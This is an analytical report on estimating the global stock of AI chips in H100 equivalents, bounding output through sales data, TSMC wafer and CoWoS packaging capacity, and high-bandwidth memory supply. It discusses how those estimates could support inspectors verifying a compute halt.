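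Epoch AI updated the database on November 24, 2026, and its published growth rates allow a rough total for this year. About 16 million H100e had been sold by September 2025, and about 4 million more were sold in the fourth quarter. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5 times a year, or about 26 percent a quarter, they were roughly 5, 6 and 8 million in the next three quarters, which brings the total to about 39 million by the end of September 2026. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. Multiplying the 16 million by that rate gives about 42 million. Both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement is only a check on the arithmetic. A reasonable estimate is 40 million H100e by the end of September, with a range of about 33 to 49 million, and about 50 million by the end of the year.

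The growth rate of 2.5 times a year, at which quarterly sales double about every nine months, replaced an earlier estimate of 3.3 times (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1). The earlier estimate came from a single trend line fitted to sales since 2022, so it included 2023, when demand for the H100 surged after the release of ChatGPT and quarterly sales grew at a rate of roughly 6 times a year. The new estimate covers only the period since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

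If sales had kept growing at the old rate of 3.3 times a year from the end of 2025, the total by the end of 2026 would be about 56 million H100e instead of 50 million. That difference is about six times the computing power of all the chips that BIS approved for China.

### Chips made, sold and running

A count based on revenue leaves out chips that a company has made but not sold. The largest known examples are two Nvidia chips meant for or later offered to China.

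When the US began requiring a license to export the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia could no longer deliver the chips it had built for Chinese customers. It took a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Reuters reported that summer that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock. The charge works out at about $7,000 per chip, well below the selling price of around $12,000, which makes sense because a write-down reflects what the inventory cost. The written-down chips still existed, and the US allowed sales again in August, but Epoch AI estimates that only 17,000 were sold in the third quarter of 2025, so most of the stock probably remained unsold at the end of September.

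These H20s make up about 3 percent of the world's chips by number, but their computing power is only about 100,000 H100e, or half a percent of the world total at the end of 2025. They could still matter for a halt, because 100,000 H100e may be enough for a frontier training run.

The H200 stock represented much more computing power. Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Nvidia had about 700,000 in inventory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 127,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter, so this was more than a year's supply at that pace. Without making any more H200s, Nvidia could have filled all the Chinese H200 licenses approved by May 2026, which covered between 272,000 and about 580,000 chips. The licensed chips might therefore not appear in 2026 factory output, because TSMC may have made them in 2025.

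Other chips have been sold but are not yet running. Nvidia may record revenue when it sells chips to a server manufacturer, before the final customer receives them, and data center operators then need time to install them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year said it took weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows for a delay of one quarter, which means about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. With a delay of two quarters, about 12 million would have been running.

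Which chips to count depends on the purpose of the estimate. The number of chips running is the best guide to how much AI training could happen on a given day. A government planning a halt would also need to count the 4 to 8 million H100e in warehouses awaiting installation, since they could be put to use within months. Chips in Nvidia's own inventory would be additional to that figure.

### Retirement and failure

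Retiring old chips has little effect on the total computing power. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips typically last three to six years, and by the end of 2026, every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 will be about three years old or more. Epoch AI's database has about 3.2 million of these chips, but their combined computing power is only 1.6 million H100e, about 3 percent of a stock of 50 million H100e. Retirement has a larger effect on a count of physical chips, because older models make up a larger share of that count.

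Epoch AI also doesn't subtract broken chips from its total. When sales grow 2.5-fold each year, the average chip is only about 13 months old, so if 5 percent of chips failed each year, only about 5 percent of all the chips ever sold would have failed. But 5 percent of a stock of 40 million H100e is 2 million H100e. An owner could hide working chips by reporting them as broken, and inspectors would have trouble disproving this from sales figures.

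### Designers missing from the database

The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI thinks the rest probably account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, although it has done only limited research on most of them:

- Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips. Most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.
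- Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has published little about how many.
- Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It probably fell short, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of that year.
- Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova are startups with few public sales figures. Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025.

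The estimates are also incomplete for the designers they cover. They begin in 2022 for Nvidia and as late as 2024 for some others. They leave out Nvidia's L40, a cheaper data center chip, as well as gaming cards, some of which can run AI models. Epoch AI also left Amazon's Trainium3 out of its early 2026 estimates because Epoch had too little evidence.

Ten percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 2 million H100e. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the time, so chips from the missing designers could have at most slightly more computing power than one of the largest AI developers was using.

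## Foundry wafers and advanced packaging as limits on output

Sales figures leave out chips that designers don't report selling. An estimate can instead start from TSMC's factories, because almost every leading accelerator needs some of their output. If TSMC could package 10 million chips in a year and known designers used enough capacity for 9 million, at most 1 million other chips were packaged on the same lines. Epoch AI does this kind of calculation in its AI Chip Components dataset, which compares what Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used with the total supply in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

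### Converting chips into wafers

An accelerator passes through TSMC as part of two different wafers. TSMC first prints the computing dies on a logic wafer. It then mounts the working dies and the memory stacks on interposers, thin pieces of silicon wiring that connect them, and it makes many interposers on one CoWoS wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has a formula for each:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

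CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

"Dies per wafer" here means the number of chips that one logic wafer could supply if every die worked. It depends on die size and the number of dies in each chip, so a wafer supplies half as many chips if each needs two dies of the same size instead of one. Die yield is typically 50 to 85 percent. It is lower for large dies because they are more likely to contain a defect.

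Packaging yield, the share of packages that work, appears in both formulas because a failed package also ruins the dies inside it. Epoch AI assumes 95 to 99 percent for the established version of CoWoS and somewhat less for the newer version that Blackwell chips use. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported yields above 98 percent in May, so this input can now be wrong by only a few percent.

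The number of packages per wafer is harder to determine. Nvidia doesn't publish the size of its interposers, so Epoch AI estimates it by laying out the dies and the memory stacks. Each stack measures about 11 by 11 millimeters. A Hopper chip has one large die with three memory positions on each side, which takes an interposer of roughly 50 by 34 millimeters. About 28 of those fit in a grid on a 300-millimeter wafer with a 3-millimeter unusable edge. A Blackwell chip has two large dies and eight memory stacks, so its interposer is about 52 by 55 millimeters, and 16 fit. The true numbers could differ by one or two.

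The table assumes that 70 percent of dies work, and that 97 percent of Hopper packages and 95 percent of Blackwell packages do:

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Computing dies per chip | 1 | 2 |
| Dies per wafer, in chips | 60 | 30 |
| Packages per CoWoS wafer | 28 | 16 |
| Logic wafers for 1 million chips | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| CoWoS wafers for 1 million chips | 37,000 | 66,000 |

A Blackwell takes nearly twice as much packaging as a Hopper but has about 2.5 times the computing power. A CoWoS wafer therefore holds about 28 H100 equivalents (H100e) if it is used for Hoppers and about 40 if it is used for Blackwells. Converting wafer counts into computing power requires knowing which chips the wafers held.

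### Matching chips to the quarter that made them

A chip sold in July probably went into packaging in May. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale and that packaging begins about 8 weeks before. Since a quarter has 13 weeks, Epoch assigns 10/13 of the logic wafers for a quarter's sales to the previous quarter, and two-thirds of the packaging. If Nvidia sells 900,000 chips between July and September, 600,000 count toward packaging in April to June and the other 300,000 toward packaging in July to September.

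These lags are approximate. An earlier Epoch AI calculation used 16 weeks for logic dies, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12. The choice matters little for logic wafers, most of which go into other products. Timing matters more for packaging, because TSMC's monthly packaging capacity was rising by about 2,700 wafers every month in 2025. The earlier calculation compared the year's chips with supply from about November 2024 to November 2025, which came to between 580,000 and 625,000 CoWoS wafers. The newer one uses the calendar year and gets about 645,000. Partly for that reason, the four designers' share was above 90 percent in the earlier calculation and is about 87 percent in the newer one.

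Some finished chips sit unsold. Epoch AI estimates their number by dividing the value of a company's inventory by what each chip costs to make. It puts that cost at $3,480 for an H200, so the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had at the end of 2025 would account for about $2.4 billion of its $8.8 billion in finished goods. They would also have used about 25,000 CoWoS wafers. If Epoch AI had counted only sales, those wafers would have been left unexplained, as if an unknown company had used them.

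Unfinished chips are harder to account for. Nvidia had another $8.8 billion worth in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent had reached the packaging stage, with a range of 55 to 82 percent. Epoch AI has no useful inventory figures for Google and Amazon, because outside partners handle the manufacturing, so it projects their early 2026 shipments instead. It thinks it probably understates what the two companies used.

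### Estimating the supply of wafers

TSMC reports the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Hopper and Blackwell chips belong to the 5-nanometer (5 nm) family, while Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use the newer 3 nm node. TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $33.1 billion for the third quarter of 2025, with 3 nm chips making up 23 percent of wafer revenue. Epoch AI puts 3 nm wafer revenue for that quarter at $6.64 billion, or 332,000 wafers at an estimated $20,000 each. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity at these nodes, so the world total was about 369,000 wafers.

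The same calculation for 5 nm, at $17,500 per wafer, gives 686,000 wafers. The two nodes total about 3.8 million wafers worldwide in 2025. Price is again the least certain input. TSMC's 3 nm output for the quarter would be 391,000 wafers at $17,000 each, the low end of Epoch AI's price range, or 302,000 at $22,000, the high end.

TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. In May 2026 it said only that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year between 2022 and 2027, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Epoch AI therefore takes analysts' figures for the end of each year and draws a straight line between them. In *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a post on the industry site SemiWiki, Nenni gave 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. A steady rise between the midpoints, from 37,500 to 70,000, averages 53,750 wafers a month,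 or 645,000 over the year.

The estimate of 645,000 for 2025 assumes that capacity rose in a straight line between the two year-end figures. If TSMC installed most of its new equipment in the autumn, output was lower than that, even if both year-end figures are right.

### The packaging left over in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87 percent of the year's CoWoS supply, or 561,000 wafers. Nvidia alone used 377,000. That leaves 84,000 wafers, spread very unevenly over the year:

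| Quarter of 2025 | CoWoS wafers available | Share used by the four designers | Wafers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 125,000 | 99% | 1,000 |
| Second | 149,000 | 83% | 25,000 |
| Third | 173,000 | 86% | 24,000 |
| Fourth | 198,000 | 84% | 32,000 |
| Year | 645,000 | 87% | 84,000 |

The quarters add up to slightly less than the year because the shares are rounded. Epoch AI considers the annual figure more reliable than the quarterly ones, since a small error in the lags moves chips from one quarter into another.

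The 84,000 wafers would have produced 2.4 million chips if they had all carried Hopper chips and every package had worked. If they had carried Blackwell chips instead, they would have produced 1.3 million, with the combined computing power of 3.4 million H100s. The Hopper figure is more realistic, because industry reports from mid-2025 suggest that the older version of CoWoS had spare capacity while the version used for Blackwell was still in short supply.

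The number of accelerators from unknown makers is probably far smaller than either figure. Meta, Microsoft and other designers outside the four used some of the packaging, and some went into chips that are not accelerators. TSMC probably also had idle lines. The four designers' share fell from 99 to 83 percent just as capacity began to expand quickly, which is consistent with TSMC adding equipment faster than customers could use it. Any extra accelerators would also have needed high-bandwidth memory, which was scarcer than packaging by late 2025.

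The figure of 84,000 wafers is a ceiling only if the estimates of total supply and of the four designers' use are both right. The low ends of SemiWiki's ranges give a supply of 600,000 wafers for the year, which leaves a remainder of 39,000. The high ends give a supply of 690,000, which leaves 129,000, enough for 3.6 million Hoppers. Epoch AI's simulation puts the probability that the four designers used more than the total supply in 2025 at about zero. So some wafers were almost certainly left over, but the estimate of how many could easily be off by half.

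Errors in the sales estimates also affect the wafer estimates. The four designers' totals imply that Amazon used about 48,000 wafers for Trainium2 chips. The March 2026 correction removed about 900,000 Trainium2s from the 2025 count. Those chips would have needed 35,000 to 40,000 wafers, nearly half of the current remainder.

A government planning a halt would want much more precision than this. A training cluster of 100,000 Hoppers needs about 3,600 CoWoS wafers, a little more than half a percent of TSMC's 2025 capacity. Analysts do not know that capacity to within 5 percent, so they can use the packaging count to rule out a hidden stock of many millions of chips from 2025, but not a stock of 100,000.

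### Why logic wafers give a looser limit

The four designers used only about 10 percent of the world's 3.8 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. Filling all of the wafers with Hopper dies would have produced enough for 110 to 190 million chips, depending on the yield, but TSMC could have packaged only about 18 million.

Subtracting the wafers that went to phones and computers could tighten the logic limit, but estimates of those wafers also have errors, and the amounts are so large that small errors matter. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers together. A 5 percent error in the count of the other 3.4 million wafers would be about 170,000 wafers, enough for about 7 million Hoppers.

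AI companies could also obtain logic capacity more easily than packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that they could outbid phone makers for existing wafers, whereas adding packaging capacity required new equipment.

AI's share of wafers is rising fast, at least at the 3 nm node. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Chiam, Xie and Wang 2026), forecast that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 are moving to that node. When AI uses 10 percent of the wafers, factories could in principle make ten times as many AI chips if they used every wafer for AI. At 60 percent they could make about 1.7 times as many, and at 86 percent about 1.2 times, similar to the packaging limit for 2025.

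The real tightening would be smaller. The forecast's AI share includes processors and networking chips, so accelerators alone take a lower share. The forecast also covers only 3 nm, while Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells, which use the 5 nm family, than Rubins in 2026. Wafers can also move between products. If TSMC moved a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPUv7s.

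Events since March broadly fit the forecast but do not confirm its percentages. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, gives the same shares but takes them from SemiAnalysis. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that 3 nm capacity was still short and that Amazon's chip unit was getting more of it. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's third-quarter earnings call, reports that high-performance computing brought in 68 percent of the company's revenue and smartphones 21 percent. Those figures cover all nodes, and high-performance computing includes more than AI. TSMC also said it was converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and planned to open new 3 nm factories in Taiwan and Arizona during 2027. If these add more wafers than SemiAnalysis allowed for, AI's share in 2027 could be below 86 percent.

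Revenue is also becoming a less reliable guide to the number of 3 nm wafers. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.2 billion for the second quarter, with 3 nm at 30 percent of wafer revenue, and $46.7 billion for the third, with 3 nm at 33 percent. If wafers still make up 87 percent of total revenue, as Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025, then at the 2025 price of $20,000 each TSMC shipped about 175,000 3 nm wafers a month in the second quarter and 224,000 a month in the third. The third-quarter figure is too high. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, put TSMC's target at 165,000 a month, and IFP gave a range of 140,000 to 200,000 for the end of the year. Even at $22,000 per wafer, the third-quarter figure would be about 204,000. TSMC has probably raised its average price, or it now gets more of its revenue from packaging and other services. Continuing to use the 2025 price would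 therefore overestimate the number of wafers.

### Packaging capacity in 2026 and 2027

TSMC has expanded its packaging faster than analysts expected. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cited a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. The SemiWiki figures that Epoch AI uses put it at 90,000 to 110,000. By March 2026, Zeng reported a target of 125,000. In July, 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reported that TSMC had planned for 110,000 but would pass 130,000. 东方财富网, a Chinese finance site, copied the story from the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) also gave 130,000 in September.

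A steady rise from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month would give about 1.2 million wafers in 2026. If the rate instead reached 100,000 by the end of the year, the midpoint of SemiWiki's forecast, the total would be 1.02 million. The difference of 180,000 wafers is more than twice the whole 2025 remainder and could hold 2.9 million Blackwells. Repeating the 2025 calculation for 2026 with the old forecast will give a ceiling far too low.

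Packaging growth is roughly consistent with sales growth. The number of wafers rises about 1.9-fold between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The switch from Hopper to Blackwell explains part of the gap, because a Blackwell wafer carries more computing power, but much of that switch had already happened by the end of 2025. Rubin chips and packaging outside TSMC would have to account for the rest.

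According to IFP, Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 of TSMC's CoWoS wafers for 2026. That would be more than twice the number Epoch AI estimates it used in 2025, and about two-thirds of 1.2 million wafers.

Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported market talk that TSMC's CoWoS output would reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. A copy of the article on a finance site described 200,000 as a low target and said optimists hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI reported a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Depending on which figure is right, TSMC could process between 2 and 2.3 million CoWoS wafers in 2027. Some of the increase could be delayed, because packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive and in July TSMC had not yet settled how to divide its orders among suppliers.

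TSMC's growth rate provides a weak check on the figure of 200,000 wafers a month. Growth of 80 percent a year for five years multiplies capacity by about 19, so capacity in 2022 would have been at most about 10,600 wafers a month. SemiWiki's figure for 2023 is 13,000 to 16,000, which is consistent with that estimate.

Chip output will become harder to estimate from wafer counts. On its October call, TSMC said it was already producing packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once. Only 10 to 12 of those fit on a wafer, compared with 16 Blackwells. Some CoWoS wafers will also go into ordinary processors. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 because AI agents are raising demand for these processors. Counting all of AMD's CoWoS wafers as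 accelerators would then overestimate its AI chip output.

### Packaging outside TSMC

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC packages all of the four designers' chips, which was a fair approximation for 2025. But if outside firms packaged 5 percent of those chips, the designers used 28,000 fewer TSMC wafers than Epoch AI estimates, and the remainder was about 112,000 wafers instead of 84,000.

The approximation is already worse for 2026. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reported in July that TSMC's outside packaging partners were adding capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) estimated 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at such partners, on top of 120,000 to 140,000 at TSMC. If the new capacity came into use evenly over the year, it would add about 330,000 wafers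 to TSMC's 1.2 million. Adding the two could overstate the total, because outside firms sometimes do only the last step, attaching a nearly finished package to its base, and that package would then be counted twice.

The main outside packaging firms are ASE, with its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s for China when it learned that the US would grant export licenses. IFP estimates that Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s between January and early March 2026. These would need about 9,000 CoWoS-type wafers, some or all of which may be missing from a count of TSMC's packaging. The H200s most likely to be licensed are therefore among the chips that a TSMC-only estimate is most likely to miss.

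Intel offers a different packaging method called EMIB, which joins dies with small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Google and Amazon have begun to use it for some TPUs and Trainium chips. A TPU that Intel packages uses no CoWoS wafer, so a count of TSMC's packaging would miss it. The chip still needs a logic wafer from TSMC, so the logic count includes it, although that count is loose.

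Samsung could produce AI chips that neither count includes, since it makes logic wafers and high-bandwidth memory and has its own packaging technology. So far it has won few large AI chip contracts. The best known are for Tesla's AI5 and AI6, and Tesla is having TSMC make those chips as well. Epoch AI allows for Samsung and other foundries by assuming that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of advanced logic capacity, but it makes no similar allowance for packaging.

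### How independent the estimates are

Epoch AI's figures for CoWoS use are close to those of several outside analysts:

| Designer and year | Epoch AI's estimate (wafers) | Outside estimate (wafers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, all Broadcom) |
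| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan, all Broadcom) |

SemiWiki put AMD at 8 percent of CoWoS demand and Google at 13 percent, while Epoch AI estimates 8.6 and about 13 percent for 2025. The largest disagreement is over Google, where JP Morgan counts everything Broadcom orders, which may include chips for Meta and other customers. If those customers account for the whole difference in 2025, they received about 15,000 of the 84,000 leftover wafers.

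SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped about 1.19 million 3 nm logic wafers in 2025. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate is 1.28 million, about 8 percent more, and is higher in every quarter. Epoch AI suspects the difference comes from its assumption of a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer, since a higher average price would mean fewer wafers.

This agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates share sources. Epoch AI takes its packaging supply partly from SemiWiki, then checks the result against SemiWiki's shares. SemiWiki's capacity figure for 2025 was a forecast, although DIGITIMES later reported 70,000 for that year, which is in the middle of SemiWiki's range. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so it may draw on the same supply-chain reports as everyone else. The sales estimates are not fully independent either. Morgan Stanley's Trainium2 forecast, which Epoch AI once used as an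 upper bound, started from CoWoS allocations, so using it to calculate how much CoWoS Amazon needed would have been circular.

Circularity would be most misleading if someone were hiding chips. If an analyst estimated TSMC's capacity by adding up its known customers' orders, a secret customer would be missing from both supply and demand, and the remainder would stay small however many chips that customer bought. Finding such a customer requires a capacity figure that doesn't depend on who the customers are. Orders for packaging equipment could supply one, because a machine adds the same capacity whoever uses it. The DIGITIMES figures for 2024 to 2026 come from equipment makers, but they were passing on what TSMC had told them. TSMC's revenue is also independent of the customer list, but it measures logic wafers, which limit output much less tightly than packaging does.

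## High-bandwidth memory as a second limit

A count of TSMC's packaging leaves out Huawei's chips, which Chinese firms package. But Huawei's chips, like most accelerators, have relied on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made mainly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An estimate of these three companies' HBM output gives a second limit on how many accelerators the world could have made, including some Chinese chips. The main weakness of this estimate is that analysts measure HBM in dollars.

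### Estimating the supply

The memory companies don't consistently report how much HBM they sell, so Epoch AI estimates world HBM revenue by dividing one company's estimated HBM revenue by its market share, as estimated by the research firm Counterpoint. SK Hynix has said that HBM made up about 30 percent of its revenue from DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM, in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth. Micron has sometimes reported HBM revenue directly, including nearly $2 billion for its fiscal quarter ending in August 2025. The world total for that quarter was about $9.5 billion if Micron had 21 percent of the market, or about $11 billion if it had 18 percent.

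The quarterly figures therefore depend heavily on market shares that nobody outside the companies can check. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual totals, which are close to published estimates of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Both estimates come from Micron, which raised its 2025 projection to "over $35 billion" during that year. Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for the same year.

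| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $2.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Second quarter | $3.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Third quarter | $4.9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Fourth quarter | $7.5 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Year | $18.4 billion | $35.1 billion |
| Share used by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD | 66% | 90% |
| Left over | $6.3 billion | $3.5 billion |

### From dollars to chips

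To convert a dollar value of HBM into a number of chips, an analyst needs the price per gigabyte and the memory in each chip. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory costs $2,115, or about $2,180 after allowing for the 3 percent of packages that fail. A billion dollars of HBM is enough for about 460,000 H200s.

The $3.5 billion of high-bandwidth memory left over in 2025 would have been enough for about 1.6 million H200s, or 770,000 B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each. The packaging left over that year was enough for 2.4 million Hopper chips, the H200's family, or 1.3 million Blackwell chips, the B300's. An unknown designer using TSMC's packaging would have needed both memory and packaging, so memory was the tighter limit for chips like these. For a chip with only 80 gigabytes, such as the H100, packaging would be the tighter limit.

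At $20 per gigabyte, the leftover memory would have been enough for only 1.2 million H200s, so anyone calculating an upper limit should use the lowest plausible price.

### What the four designers left over

The four designers' share of HBM rose from about 66 percent in 2024 to about 90 percent in 2025, and Nvidia's alone rose from 46 to 69 percent. Epoch AI attributes the increases to Nvidia's chips carrying much more memory and to US export restrictions that took effect in December 2024 and sharply reduced China's purchases. By the fourth quarter of 2025, the four were using an estimated 97 percent of supply.

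The amount of HBM left over in 2025 is less certain than the amount of packaging. In about 5 percent of Epoch AI's simulation runs, the four designers used more HBM than the estimated supply, compared with almost none of the runs for packaging. Some memory was therefore probably left over. TrendForce's estimates of the same four companies' shares add up to 95 percent, which would leave about $1.8 billion instead of $3.5 billion. The estimates leave out any memory that Google and Amazon had stockpiled, which would reduce the remainder further.

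The memory for a hidden cluster of 100,000 H200s would have cost about $220 million, or 0.6 percent of the 2025 market, so this remainder cannot rule out such a cluster either.

### Why dollars are a poor unit in 2026

The same method is less reliable for 2026 because memory prices have moved so much since late 2025. One problem is the step that takes HBM as a share of DRAM revenue. S&P Global (2026) reported forecasts that SK Hynix's average price for ordinary DRAM would rise 78 percent in 2026, while HBM prices would rise much less. Suppose the company starts with $10 billion of DRAM revenue, 40 percent of it from HBM. If ordinary DRAM prices rise 78 percent and nothing else changes, total DRAM revenue becomes $14.7 billion and HBM's share falls to 27 percent. An analyst who still assumed 40 percent would estimate HBM revenue at $5.9 billion instead of $4 billion, nearly 50 percent too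 high.

HBM prices also depend on when a buyer signed its contract. Suppliers set prices once a year, so contracts don't immediately reflect changes in the market (TrendForce, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, 2026). Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, and early prices for HBM3e, then the leading generation, were well below those of 2025 (TrendForce, 2025). A shortage later pushed prices up.

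Different customers may also pay different prices for the same product. The investment bank Cantor heard at an industry event in August that SK Hynix was charging about $32 per gigabyte for HBM4, the next generation, to Nvidia, $36 to Broadcom and $40 to AMD (박 2026, *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). Ten billion dollars would buy about 313 million gigabytes at Nvidia's price but 250 million at AMD's. Memory industry sources expect HBM prices to more than double in 2027 (Han 2026, *HBM prices set to double in 2027*). If they do, applying a 2026 price to 2027 revenue would make the estimated amount of memory more than twice the true amount.

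The amount of memory in each chip is changing too. In June, TrendForce expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to have 384 gigabytes. By August, Nvidia was considering smaller configurations because memory was scarce, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). Epoch AI cites reports of versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, which would let Nvidia make twice as many chips with the same amount of memory.

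Analysts can avoid the price problem by counting the wafers that memory companies use for HBM, as Epoch AI does in its forecasts of Nvidia's output for 2026 to 2028. Converting wafers to memory capacity is also uncertain, however, because HBM yields much less memory per wafer than ordinary DRAM. TrendForce estimates that HBM will take about 22 percent of the three companies' DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but provide only 9 percent of the memory capacity they produce.

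### The stockpiling of late 2024

The clearest test of the method came in the fourth quarter of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about 36 percent of that quarter's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, did not go to the four designers. Much of it probably went to China. BIS announced HBM export controls on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31. Between those dates, Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, and Chinese customers had known for months that controls were coming.

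Epoch AI assumes that most of the stacks held 16 gigabytes and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte. Seven million stacks would have been worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or roughly 50 to 65 percent of the unexplained amount. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so seven million were enough for about 1.75 million chips. The later 910C uses eight, so they would have been enough for 875,000. If 20 percent of packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, the totals would be 1.4 million 910Bs or 700,000 910Cs.

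The episode shows that the method can detect a very large purchase by an untracked buyer, though not from percentages alone. The four designers used 64 to 68 percent of supply throughout 2024, so about a third was unexplained in every quarter. The change was clearer in the dollar value of the unexplained supply, which rose from about $1.7 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, then fell to $940 million in early 2025, after the controls took effect. An analyst who knew nothing about the controls might have noticed the rise and fall but could not have told from these figures where the memory had gone.

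The method could also have missed the purchase. Epoch AI calculates the world total mainly from SK Hynix's and Micron's revenue, so Samsung's sales affect it only through Counterpoint's market shares. If Counterpoint had not noticed Samsung's December shipments, it would have overstated the other two companies' shares. The estimated total would then have been too small, and so would the unexplained remainder.

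### When the stockpile became chips

The stacks sold in December 2024 would have gone into chips in early 2025 if the usual eight-week lag between packaging and sale had applied, but Huawei used them over about two years.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks in all, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Epoch AI uses this figure to work out how much was left at the start of 2026:

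- If Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, at 16 gigabytes each, it had about 166 million gigabytes.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. After allowing for failed packages, these used about 122 million gigabytes.
- The remaining 45 million gigabytes were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

Memory sales can therefore limit how many chips a buyer makes over several years, but they are a poor guide to how many it makes in any one year. Nvidia also stocks memory. It had roughly $1.4 billion of HBM not yet put into chips, based on its January 2026 accounts and Epoch AI's assumptions about what its raw materials contain. At $15 per gigabyte, that is enough for about 300,000 B300s. Inspectors enforcing a halt would need to count stockpiled memory as well as finished chips, because a company could use its stockpile to make more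 accelerators after memory sales stopped.

### Chinese output in 2025

The only official US figure for Huawei's AI chip output is much lower than the outside estimates. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues put the number at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, and considered Kessler's figure far too low. Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Kessler's written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), gave no newer figure.

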